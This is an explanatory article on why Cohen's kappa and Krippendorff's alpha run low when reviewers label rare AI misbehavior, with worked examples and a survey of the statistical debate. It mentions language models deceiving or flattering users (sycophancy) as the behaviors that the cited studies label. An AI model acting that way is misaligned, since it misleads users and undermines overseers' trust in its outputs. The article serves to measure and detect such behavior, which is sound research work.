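# Measuring reviewer agreement on rare AI misbehavior labels: why kappa and alpha can be low when raw agreement is high

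## Agreement between two reviewers and the correction for chance

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which reviewers who classify the same items independently put them into the same categories. Medical researchers and content analysts have long measured it for classifications that depend on judgment, such as when several pathologists grade the same biopsies. AI safety researchers now measure it for reviewers who decide whether a language model misbehaved in a transcript, the written record of what the model received and produced. The misbehavior might be deception (trying to make someone believe something false) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). A reviewer may be a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. A flag is a reviewer's judgment that the behavior is present.

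When the behavior is rare, two reviewers can assign the same label to 98% of the transcripts and still score about 0.49 on Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. On both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 98% and the 0.49 are both correct, and they differ because kappa and alpha subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. The calculation can be followed using a table with four counts.

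### Why several reviewers label the same transcripts

Labeling a transcript as deceptive takes judgment, because no instrument can measure deception directly. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied how confident language models sound when they mislead, which required a deception label on every response. The benchmarks supplied a reference for each item, such as the true statement or the honest course of action. But a response that contradicts the reference may be an ordinary mistake, so the reference alone could not determine the label. The paper's rubric required an LLM judge to identify who would be misled, what false belief the response would create, and what evidence pointed to intent rather than error. If the evidence did not distinguish deception from an innocent explanation, the judge had to answer "none". Careful readers can disagree on each of these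 points.

Having several reviewers label the same transcripts shows how much the labels depend on the reviewer. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures, that if different people produce consistently similar labels, we can infer that they understand the written guidelines in a similar way and can expect them to keep applying the guidelines consistently. This inference matters because most large collections get only one label per item. Researchers have several reviewers label a small subset, measure agreement there, and apply the result to the rest.

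Recent work on AI misbehavior follows this pattern with variations. The existing benchmark DeceptionBench had labels from an LLM judge and no human labels to check them against, so for *DECOR* (2026) two specialists in LLM deception each labeled all 600 scenarios under study. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), two reviewers labeled 60 items without seeing any LLM judge's answers, then settled their disagreements. The researchers used the consensus as the standard for choosing among candidate judges.

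An agreement figure is meaningful only if reviewers assigned their labels before talking to one another. Artstein and Poesio list content analyst Klaus Krippendorff's conditions: step-by-step written instructions, clear criteria for choosing reviewers, and reviewers who work independently. They also warn against relying on experts, especially long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research well rather than because the instructions are clear. This warning applies to some of the AI studies. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three reviewers labeled the 48 test interactions without discussing them, but two of the three were authors of the paper. Outside reviewers using the same written rubric might well have agreed less.

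### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, reviewers A and B read the same 1,000 transcripts and look for deception. They both flag 10 transcripts, A alone flags another 10, B alone flags a different 10, and neither flags the remaining 970.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A does not flag** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

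Raw agreement is the share of transcripts on which the two reviewers give the same label. Here it is (10 + 970) / 1,000, or 98%. Based on the row and column totals, reviewers A and B each flag 2% of transcripts.

### Agreement and correctness

The table contains no information about which transcripts really are deceptive. Four other quantities depend on that:

- Prevalence is the true share of transcripts that contain the behavior.
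- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reviewer flags.
- Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that a reviewer leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of a reviewer's flagged transcripts that are true cases.

Very different sets of true labels could have produced the same four counts. The next table shows three examples, again with illustrative numbers. Because the counts are symmetrical, the figures apply to both A and B.

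| What is true | True cases | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shared flags are right, the lone flags wrong | 10 | 1% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| The lone flags are right, the shared flags wrong | 20 | 2% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Every flag is right, and both reviewers miss 30 further cases | 60 | 6% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Raw agreement is 98% in every row, and each agreement coefficient is also the same in every row, because the coefficients depend only on the four counts. But of the 2,000 labels the reviewers assigned, 20 are wrong in the top row, 40 in the middle row and 80 in the bottom row. If the question has a right answer, exactly one of the two labels is wrong whenever the reviewers disagree. The 20 disagreements therefore imply at least 20 wrong labels, but they set no maximum, because a mistake that both reviewers make looks the same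 as a correct agreement.

Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. A rubric can cause the same problem. Suppose the instructions do not mention fiction, and both reviewers flag a model for writing a lying character in a story its user asked for. They will agree on every such story and mislabel all of them. (Asad and colleagues list transparent fiction among ten innocent explanations that their judge had to rule out.) Two LLM judges built on the same underlying model would probably share many such mistakes, so high agreement between them is weaker evidence that the labels are correct than high agreement between reviewers with different blind spots.

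Reviewers who often disagree cannot both be right, so their labels, as they stand, are a poor basis for anything that needs correct ones. Even when reviewers agree, someone has to check by other means whether they are right. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* uses human consensus labels for this check. The researchers could count how many of a judge's "lie" labels the consensus rejected, and they set a limit on that share in addition to a minimum kappa. The check is only as good as the consensus, since two people could also have been wrong together.

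### Why raw agreement says little about a rare behavior

If A and B marked all 1,000 transcripts "no" without reading them, their raw agreement would be 100%, higher than that of the two reviewers who read them, but their labels would be useless for finding deception.

Raw agreement can be high even when the reviewers never flag the same transcript. If each flags 20 transcripts, as before, but with no overlap, they disagree on 40 transcripts and agree on the 960 that neither flagged. Raw agreement is then 96%, the lowest it can be with 20 flags each. The 98% in the running example is therefore halfway between no overlap in the flags and complete overlap, but a reader who sees "98% agreement" will not take it that way.

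Numbers like these occur in practice. One benchmark that Asad and colleagues used, ThoughtCrime, asks two-option questions about ethically charged decisions. For prompts that did not ask for a false answer, their judge flagged between 0% and 1% of responses. A reviewer who answered "no" to everything would match that judge on about 99 responses in 100.

Two reviewers can agree on most items and still do no better than chance, even when no category is extremely rare. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching page from the University of York, has an example in which one pair of observers agrees on 80% of subjects and another pair agrees on 68%. The second pair's ratings are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one observer's rating doesn't help predict the other's, so their agreement is exactly what chance would produce. Artstein and Poesio give an example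 closer to rare labels. If 95% of items belong in one category and 5% in the other, two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on about 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recount in their review of the many extensions that followed. He wanted a measure that corrects for chance when two reviewers sort items into unordered categories. The formula compares the agreement that the reviewers achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

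kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction depends on chance agreement, the share of transcripts on which the reviewers would give the same label without any shared judgment. Cohen calculated it from each reviewer's own flag rate, assuming that each reviewer kept their number of flags but placed them at random, independently of the other. The calculation for the running example follows.

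1. A flags 2% of transcripts and B flags 2%. By chance, both would flag the same transcript with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
2. A leaves 98% unflagged and so does B. By chance, both would leave the same transcript unflagged with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604.
3. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608.
4. Kappa is (0.9800 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49.

Chance alone would give the two reviewers the same label on about 961 of the 1,000 transcripts. They matched on 980, which is 19 more than chance, and perfect agreement would be 39 more. Kappa is 19 divided by 39, or about 0.49. This does not mean that the reviewers are right 49% of the time, or that they agree on 49% of any group of transcripts counted in the table.

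The textbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives a fictitious table in which two raters agree on 75 of 100 subjects. One rater puts 55 subjects in category 1 and the other puts 40 there, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49, and kappa is 0.26 / 0.51, or about 0.51. This is slightly higher than kappa for the two deception reviewers, even though their raw agreement is 23 percentage points higher. The main difference is that the textbook categories are similar in size, while deception is rare in the running example.

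Chance agreement can't be observed, so it has to be estimated from a model of how reviewers behave when they are not exercising judgment, and statisticians dispute the model. The textbook chapter says chance agreement occurs when raters cannot tell where an item belongs and guess; with only two options, guesses often coincide. If analysts knew which items drew guesses, they could exclude those items and measure agreement on the rest, but a table of counts doesn't show how reviewers arrived at each label. Cohen's solution treats every label as though it might have been a random draw at the reviewer's usual rate. In the running example, this means attributing about 960 shared "no" labels to chance, although many of those transcripts may have been so plainly clean that no one had to guess. The chapter's author considers the intuition behind kappa sound and the formula flawed. Artstein and Poesio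 defend the correction, arguing that a reliable reviewer has to be able to tell the categories apart and that careless labeling also produces high agreement when one category is very common.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

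alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If the reviewers never disagree, the fraction is zero and alpha is 1. If they disagree as often as they would with random labeling, the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0.

In the running example the reviewers disagree on 20 of 1,000 transcripts, so observed disagreement is 0.0200. For the expected disagreement, Krippendorff pools the labels and disregards who assigned them. The pool holds 2,000 labels, of which 40 are flags and 1,960 are "no". Now draw two labels from the pool at random, without putting the first one back. They differ if one is a flag and the other a "no", in either order, and the probability of that is

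2 × (40 / 2,000) × (1,960 / 1,999) = 0.0392

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0200 / 0.0392 = 0.49.

For two reviewers and a yes-or-no label, Krippendorff simplifies this calculation to 1 − (disagreements × (total labels − 1)) / (flags × "no" labels). In the running example, this again gives 1 − (20 × 1,999) / (40 × 1,960) = 0.49.

His own demonstration uses two observers, Meg and Owen, who judge ten items and disagree on four. Their 20 labels include 6 of one kind and 14 of the other, so alpha is 1 − (4 × 19) / (6 × 14) = 0.095. Their 60% raw agreement is therefore barely better than chance. The example is also small enough to show the effect of alpha's small-sample correction. The formula uses 19 instead of 20 because drawing one label from a pool of 20 leaves 19 to draw from. Without the correction, alpha would be 0.048. With 1,000 transcripts, the correction changes only the fourth decimal place.

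### Own flag rates and pooled flag rates

Without the small-sample correction, Meg and Owen's alpha would equal Scott's pi, which William Scott proposed in 1955, five years before Cohen's paper. Pi has the same form as kappa, but Scott computed chance agreement from one pooled flag rate for both reviewers, whereas Cohen used a separate rate for each. Alpha also uses a pooled rate, so pi and alpha are nearly identical on any sizeable set of yes-or-no labels.

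When both reviewers flag equally often, the pooled rate equals each reviewer's own rate, so kappa and pi are equal. They differ when one reviewer flags more often than the other. The illustrative examples in the table below all have 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which both reviewers flagged, and differ only in how many transcripts each reviewer flagged alone.

| Flags by A | Flags by B | Raw agreement | Kappa | Scott's pi | Alpha |
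|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 98% | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 30 | 10 | 98% | 0.492 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

Kappa is never lower than pi. Some statisticians consider this a defect because reviewers with different labeling habits seem to get a higher score than reviewers with similar ones. Artstein and Poesio think this complaint is overstated and that the choice of coefficient depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Researchers most often want to know whether a labeling procedure would give the same results with other reviewers. In that case, differences in habits are a fault of the procedure and the coefficient should fully reflect them, so pi or alpha is the right measure.

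To argue for kappa, they imagine an investor who consults two analysts, an optimist inclined to say "buy" and a pessimist inclined to say "sell". These two will agree less often than like-minded analysts, but when they do agree, the investor has better reason to trust the advice. Similarly, a flag on a transcript carries more weight if it comes from both a strict reviewer and a lenient one. Unlike pi, kappa accounts for this. By the same reasoning, kappa seems a reasonable choice when the question concerns only two particular reviewers, such as one LLM judge and the human consensus it has to match.

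The choice of coefficient seldom matters much in practice. Even in the last row of the table, where A flags ten times as often as B, the coefficients differ by about 0.03, and all of them indicate poor agreement. Artstein and Poesio note that the gap shrinks as agreement and the number of reviewers increase. They also correctly reject the common advice that the pooled coefficients, pi and alpha, are valid only when reviewers have similar flag rates.

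### More than two reviewers, and missing labels

Cohen's original formula takes two reviewers. With three or more, raw agreement needs a new definition, because some reviewers may agree on a transcript while others don't. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss defined it as the share of reviewer pairs who agree on a transcript, averaged over all transcripts. If two of three reviewers flag a transcript, one of the three pairs agrees, so the transcript contributes one third. Fleiss computed chance agreement from the pooled labels of all reviewers. The name "Fleiss' kappa" has caused decades of confusion, because this pooling makes the statistic an extension of Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Davies and Fleiss extended Cohen's kappa to several reviewers in 1982, with a separate flag rate for each.

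*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses both Fleiss' and Cohen's kappa. Three expert reviewers independently labeled 70 pairs of posts and model responses from each dataset, and the researchers used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among the three. GPT-4.1, acting as an LLM judge, labeled the same pairs. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure its agreement with the humans' majority vote, a comparison between two sets of labels.

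Alpha works for any number of reviewers without modification. On complete data it gives almost the same value as Fleiss' kappa. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, a 2016 simulation study by Zapf, Castell and colleagues, compared the two coefficients in 81 combinations of sample size, number of reviewers, number of categories and strength of agreement, and found that their true values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

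Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle missing labels differently. Fleiss' kappa requires a label from every reviewer on every item, so the analyst has to discard any item with a gap. Alpha keeps every item that has at least two labels. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers judge 12 units and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One unit has only one label, which can't be paired with another, so alpha is calculated from the other 40 labels. Zapf and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by deleting 10%, 25% or 50% of them at random in three of their scenarios. With 10% missing, both coefficients stayed close to their true values. With 50% missing, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios, while alpha remained stable.

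That simulation deleted labels at random, but missing labels in AI studies may not be random. An LLM judge sometimes returns output that can't be parsed, or a model's response breaks off before there is anything to grade. Asad and colleagues excluded such responses from every rate they reported. If a judge tends to fail on long or convoluted transcripts, and reviewers also tend to disagree on those, the remaining labels will make agreement look higher than it is. Alpha doesn't correct for this, because it too can only use the labels that exist.

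### When nobody flags anything

The two reviewers who mark all 1,000 transcripts "no" have a raw agreement of 1. Each reviewer's flag rate is 0, so chance agreement is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Kappa is then (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), which is undefined. Alpha is also undefined because it divides by expected disagreement. The pooled labels contain no flags, so two labels drawn from the pool can never differ, and expected disagreement is zero. Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa are undefined for the same reason.

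When neither reviewer flags anything, kappa is undefined, and *cohen_kappa_score* in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, returns "not a number" with a warning. Since version 1.9, it can instead return a fixed value between −1 and 1 that the user chooses. Anyone who averages kappa over many behaviors has to decide how to handle those that neither reviewer flagged. Substituting 1 would record perfect agreement about a behavior that neither reviewer identified, and substituting 0 would record chance-level agreement where the reviewers never disagreed. Leaving the behavior out of the average and reporting that nobody flagged it avoids both problems.

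When both reviewers label all 1,000 transcripts "no", kappa and alpha are undefined, but a change to one transcript's labels is enough to define them. If both reviewers flag it, they still agree on every transcript and the labels now include both "yes" and "no", so both coefficients are exactly 1. If only A flags it, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 99.9%, so both coefficients are exactly 0.

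## Why kappa and alpha fall when the behavior is rare

Reviewers A and B agree on 980 of 1,000 transcripts and each flags 20, which gives a kappa and an alpha of 0.49. If the behavior were common and raw agreement were the same, both coefficients would be nearly twice as high. The table below compares the running example with a second invented set of 1,000 transcripts, in which each reviewer flags 500.

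| | Rare behavior | Common behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 490 |
| Only A flags | 10 | 10 |
| Only B flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 970 | 490 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 96% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Alpha | 0.49 | 0.96 |

The reviewers disagree on 20 transcripts in both columns, but chance alone would produce much less disagreement for the rare behavior. Two reviewers who each flagged 20 transcripts at random would disagree on about 39, and two who each flagged 500 at random would disagree on about 500. Kappa, like alpha, can be written as one minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, so it is 1 − 20/39.2 = 0.49 for the rare behavior and 1 − 20/500 = 0.96 for the common one.

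Kappa falls as reviewers flag fewer transcripts, even when raw agreement stays at 98%. It is 0.89 when each reviewer flags 10% of the transcripts, 0.79 at 5%, and 0.49 at 2%. When each flags 1%, 98% agreement means they never flag the same transcript, and kappa is −0.01.

Kappa falls when nearly all ratings are "yes", just as it does when nearly all are "no", because the formula treats both labels alike. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners rated the left eyes of 60 animals as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of the shared ratings were "yes" and only 1 was "no", and kappa was 0.18. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers changed the shared ratings to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the number of disagreements the same. Kappa rose to 0.77.

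### Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes

A. R. Feinstein and D. V. Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, in an article titled *High agreement but low kappa*. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, restate the two paradoxes that the article identified:

- Kappa can be low although raw agreement is high, when most items fall into one category.
- Kappa can be higher when two reviewers lean toward opposite categories than when they lean toward the same one, although raw agreement is equal.

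The two columns above show the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. For the paradox about opposite leanings, suppose two reviewers agree on 60 of 100 transcripts. If each flags 70, chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is 0.05. If one flags 70 and the other flags 30, chance agreement is 0.42 and kappa is 0.31. Kappa is much higher for the reviewers with opposite leanings, although raw agreement is the same.

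For rare labels, unequal flag rates have little effect on kappa. Two reviewers' flag rates cannot differ by more than the share of transcripts on which they disagree, so at 98% raw agreement the gap is at most 2 percentage points. Compared with two reviewers who both flag at the average rate, a gap lowers chance agreement by half the square of the gap, which here is at most 0.02²/2 = 0.0002. If A made all 20 of the flags that only one reviewer gave in the running example, giving counts of 10, 20, 0 and 970, kappa would be 0.492 instead of 0.490, as in the earlier comparison with Scott's pi.

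The paradox of high agreement and low kappa is therefore the one that matters for AI misbehavior. *Measuring agreement among several raters* points out that it affects every coefficient built like kappa whenever observed and chance agreement are both high. The paper proposes a coefficient for classifications with several categories, and warns that the problem can then be hidden in a single category's contribution to the total. It advises calculating and checking the value for each category. The same applies to a rubric that covers deception, sycophancy and several other behaviors, where a respectable overall figure may hide a value near zero for the rarest behavior. In a companion article, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive decisions and agreement on negative decisions separately.

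### The same reviewers at different prevalences

When a pair of reviewers moves from a test set full of deception to ordinary traffic, their raw agreement changes too. Comparing tables with the same raw agreement therefore shows how the formula behaves, but not what happens to those reviewers. To see the effect of prevalence alone, we have to hold the reviewers' skill fixed.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the deceptive transcripts (sensitivity, Se = 0.80) and wrongly flag 2% of the clean ones (specificity, Sp = 0.98). Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group, so a mistake by one reviewer doesn't change the chance that the other makes one. We can then calculate kappa from prevalence in four steps.

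1. Each reviewer's flag rate, p, is prevalence × Se + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp). The first term counts true flags and the second counts false ones.
2. Both reviewers flag the same transcript with probability prevalence × Se² + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp)².
3. If they placed their flags at random, both would flag the same transcript with probability p². Subtracting this from the result of step 2 leaves prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (Se + Sp − 1)².
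4. With complete overlap they would both flag a share p of the transcripts, which exceeds p² by p(1 − p). Kappa is the excess they achieved divided by this maximum.

kappa = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (Se + Sp − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

Se + Sp − 1 is the rate at which a reviewer flags true cases minus the rate at which the reviewer flags clean transcripts. Here it is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. Alpha is nearly equal to kappa in this setting because the reviewers flag equally often. The next table gives illustrative figures from the formula at four prevalences.

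| Prevalence | Kappa | Raw agreement | One reviewer's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 82% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 93% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.22 | 96% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 96% | 4% |

Reviewer skill is the same in every row. Raw agreement rises as the behavior gets rarer because reviewers disagree on 32% of true cases but only 4% of clean transcripts, and clean transcripts make up more of the sample. Kappa barely changes as prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, then drops steeply as prevalence approaches the rate of false flags. At a prevalence of about 2.4%, half of all flags are false and kappa is 0.39.

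Kappa and raw agreement also moved in opposite directions in hospital data. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared hospitals' administrative records with patients' charts. For heart attacks, the two sources disagreed on about 5.5% of a random sample with a prevalence of 8.38%, and on about 12% of a restricted sample with a prevalence of 29.84%. Kappa was nevertheless higher in the restricted sample, which the researchers attributed partly to prevalence. They also cautioned that they could not know the "true" kappa against which to judge either value.

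### How false flags lower kappa

Among 10,000 transcripts at 50% prevalence, each of the two reviewers flags 4,000 deceptive transcripts and 100 clean ones. At 0.1% prevalence, each flags 8 deceptive transcripts and about 200 clean ones. True flags have fallen 500-fold, while false flags have doubled.

False flags lower kappa because independent reviewers seldom make the same ones. At 1% prevalence, each reviewer flags 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, 278 in all. Both reviewers flag 64 of the deceptive transcripts but only about 4 of the clean ones, so they share about 68 flags. They would share about 8 if they placed their flags at random and 278 if they agreed completely. Kappa is therefore (68 − 8) / (278 − 8), or 0.22.

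When the behavior is rare and specificity is high, the formula has a simple approximation. Both 1 − prevalence and 1 − p are close to 1, and Se + Sp − 1 is close to Se, so kappa is roughly prevalence × Se² / p. Since prevalence × Se / p is the reviewer's precision, this gives

kappa ≈ sensitivity × precision

At 1% prevalence, the approximation (sensitivity times precision) gives 0.80 × 0.29 = 0.23, and the exact value is 0.22. At 0.1% it gives 0.03, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. For common behaviors the approximation is too high. At 50% prevalence it gives 0.78, and the exact value is 0.63. The product is the chance that a random transcript flagged by A is truly deceptive and B flags it too. Precision is the chance that the transcript is deceptive, and sensitivity is the chance that B flags it if it is.

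Missed cases alone would not make kappa fall as the behavior gets rarer. The next table, again illustrative, keeps sensitivity at 0.80 and varies specificity.

| Prevalence | Kappa if Sp = 0.98 | Kappa if Sp = 0.998 | Kappa if Sp = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

Two reviewers who never flag a clean transcript get a higher kappa as deception becomes rarer, even if each misses a fifth of the deceptive transcripts. With a specificity of 0.998, kappa holds up at 1% prevalence but drops at 0.1%, where prevalence is again below the rate of false flags. Improving sensitivity helps much less than improving specificity. At 1% prevalence, two reviewers with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.98 reach a kappa of only 0.33. Researchers who want a higher kappa on a rare behavior should therefore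 first fix whatever makes reviewers flag clean transcripts, such as a rubric that does not separate honest mistakes from deception.

These calculations assume that measurement quality is constant and that the errors of paired measurements are independent. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, warn that these assumptions may not hold.

Reviewers' error rates probably do change between datasets. Ordinary traffic contains many recipes and spreadsheet formulas that no reviewer would mistake for deception, whereas clean transcripts from a test built to provoke deception often look suspicious. A reviewer with a specificity of 0.98 on the test set might reach 0.998 on ordinary traffic, and kappa would then fall less than it does in the first column.

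When reviewers make the same errors, kappa rises even though their labels are no more accurate. Suppose two LLM judges misread the same kind of harmless transcript, so that half of each judge's false flags fall on transcripts the other also flags wrongly. At 1% prevalence, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.57 while precision stays at 29%. Kappa is approximately sensitivity times precision only when reviewers err independently.

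### Whether the fall is a defect

Statisticians have argued about this for decades. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that, of dozens of coefficients, Krippendorff's alpha is dominant in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields. It also reports that a growing number of authors since 2013 have complained about the paradoxes the two produce.

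Critics of kappa expect an agreement coefficient to rise when reviewers agree more. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) asked three evaluators to classify 57 randomized clinical trials. When the evaluators rated trial quality as good or poor, categories of fairly similar size, observed agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.74. When they judged whether investigators had randomized individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84% but kappa was 0.04. Nearly all the trials had randomized individuals. Zec and colleagues concluded that kappa was misleading about evaluators who mostly agreed, and recommended Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently.

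The reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 strengthen the critics' case. Zec and colleagues cite the convention that a kappa above 0.6 indicates high agreement and one below 0.4 indicates discordance. By that convention, these reviewers agree well at 10% prevalence and are discordant at 1%. Their sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so a researcher who dismissed them for the lower kappa would be blaming them for how rare the behavior was in the population they were given. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* concludes that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies.

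Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend kappa's fall as "exactly what is desired". Two reviewers who each say "yes" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items even if they rate independently. An observed agreement of 80% could indicate shared judgment when the categories are balanced, but it is the lowest agreement possible when both reviewers say "yes" 90% of the time. They argue that any reasonable measure has to depend on both raw agreement and prevalence, and that the complaints about kappa have been exaggerated.

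Krippendorff's defense of alpha rests on his definition of reliability in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* as the ability to rely on something, in this case the data that reviewers generate. By his account, alpha is zero when observers cannot distinguish among the items, so he insists that the labels vary enough to support an estimate of reliability. If nearly every label is "no", the reviewers have had almost no chance to show that they can tell a deceptive transcript from a clean one. They might agree on clean transcripts because they are skilled, or because they never look for deception.

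Zec and colleagues' data support him more than they support the critics. One of the three evaluators put all 57 trials in the "individual" category, while the other two found 4 and 6 trials that had randomized communities. When one reviewer puts every item in the same category and the other does not, kappa between them is exactly 0, however often they match. With so few community trials, the 95% confidence interval for the reported kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. The evaluators also classified trial designs, with 72% agreement and a kappa of 0.23. Zec and colleagues attribute the heavy use of the most common design partly to evaluators who lacked the expertise to recognize the less common ones, so a low kappa was a fair result for that classification.

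In *Do Not Force Agreement*, a reply to Krippendorff, Feng and Zhao (2016) dispute his argument on three grounds, including his definition of reliability, which they call an arbitrary change from his earlier ones. They think reliability concerns reviewers' ability to give consistent results, which is separate from a researcher's ability to rely on the data.

Their second objection is to how alpha accounts for chance. Reviewers guess more when a task is hard, so chance agreement should rise with difficulty. Feng and Zhao cite a controlled experiment and a simulation in which the chance agreement used in alpha fell as the task got harder. They conclude that this quantity measures how lopsided the labels are and has little to do with guessing. This is a good objection to the word "chance", since nobody has to guess about an obviously clean transcript. It is a weaker objection to the narrower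 claim that alpha shows how well the labels separate one group of transcripts from another, because that claim does not depend on how reviewers chose their labels.

Feng and Zhao also report that high agreement with low alpha persists when the data contain enough information by Krippendorff's own criterion. Similarly, at 0.1% prevalence, the reviewers in the prevalence table would each flag about 2,080 of 100,000 transcripts, which is plenty of variation, but kappa would still be 0.03. So kappa on a rare label can be low because the sample contains too few flags to show whether the reviewers can recognize the behavior, in which case labeling more transcripts will help. It can also be low because the reviewers flag many transcripts but seldom the same ones, in which case labeling more will only confirm the low value.

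Separating the two questions resolves much of the dispute. Critics of kappa want to know how good the reviewers are, which is the same in every row of the prevalence table. Krippendorff wants to know whether the labels can support a conclusion, and that depends on prevalence, because a flag is almost certainly right at 50% prevalence and almost certainly wrong at 0.1%. Someone who hires or trains reviewers can reasonably object to a figure that drops when the reviewers have done nothing differently, but someone who intends to treat the flagged transcripts as deceptive needs the figure to drop as the flags become less reliable.

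When false flags outnumber true ones, differences between groups also look smaller than they are. Thompson and Walter relate kappa to this effect on the odds ratio, a standard measure of how much more common something is in one group than in another. When reviewers make errors at the same rate in both groups, the odds ratio shrinks toward the value for no difference. For example, if one model deceives in 1% of transcripts and another in 2%, each of the two illustrative reviewers will flag 2.8% of the first model's transcripts and 3.6% of the second's, so the rate appears to rise by about a quarter when it doubles.

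A single kappa value isn't enough to answer both questions. The reviewers above have a kappa of 0.22 at 1% prevalence, with 96% raw agreement. Two much less accurate reviewers, each correct on 73.5% of deceptive transcripts and 73.5% of clean ones, also have a kappa of 0.22 at 50% prevalence, with 61% raw agreement. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (published online in 2018) concludes that, because kappa depends on prevalence, it can't support general statements about the reproducibility of a diagnosis, and that studies should never report it alone.

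### Six LLM judges on safety

The same disagreement over interpretation appears within a single study of LLM judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) is a study done on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The researchers had GPT-4o-Mini respond to 300 queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 queries about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. They used Google Translate to translate each English query and response into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe and whether it was a refusal. The study had no human labels to compare with the judges' answers.

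The researchers measured each judge's consistency with itself by treating its verdicts on the six language versions as if they came from six reviewers. Translating a response should not change whether it is safe, so a consistent judge would give all six versions the same label. The table shows some results for the safety question on the advice queries, where overlap is the percentage agreement between versions.

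| Judge | Overlap across languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | undefined |
| Command-A | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.07% | 0.51 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-Mini, which had also written the responses, gave the same label every time, so alpha was undefined. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had by far the lowest overlap but the highest alpha of the four. It judged most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. Both labels therefore appeared often enough for chance agreement to be moderate.

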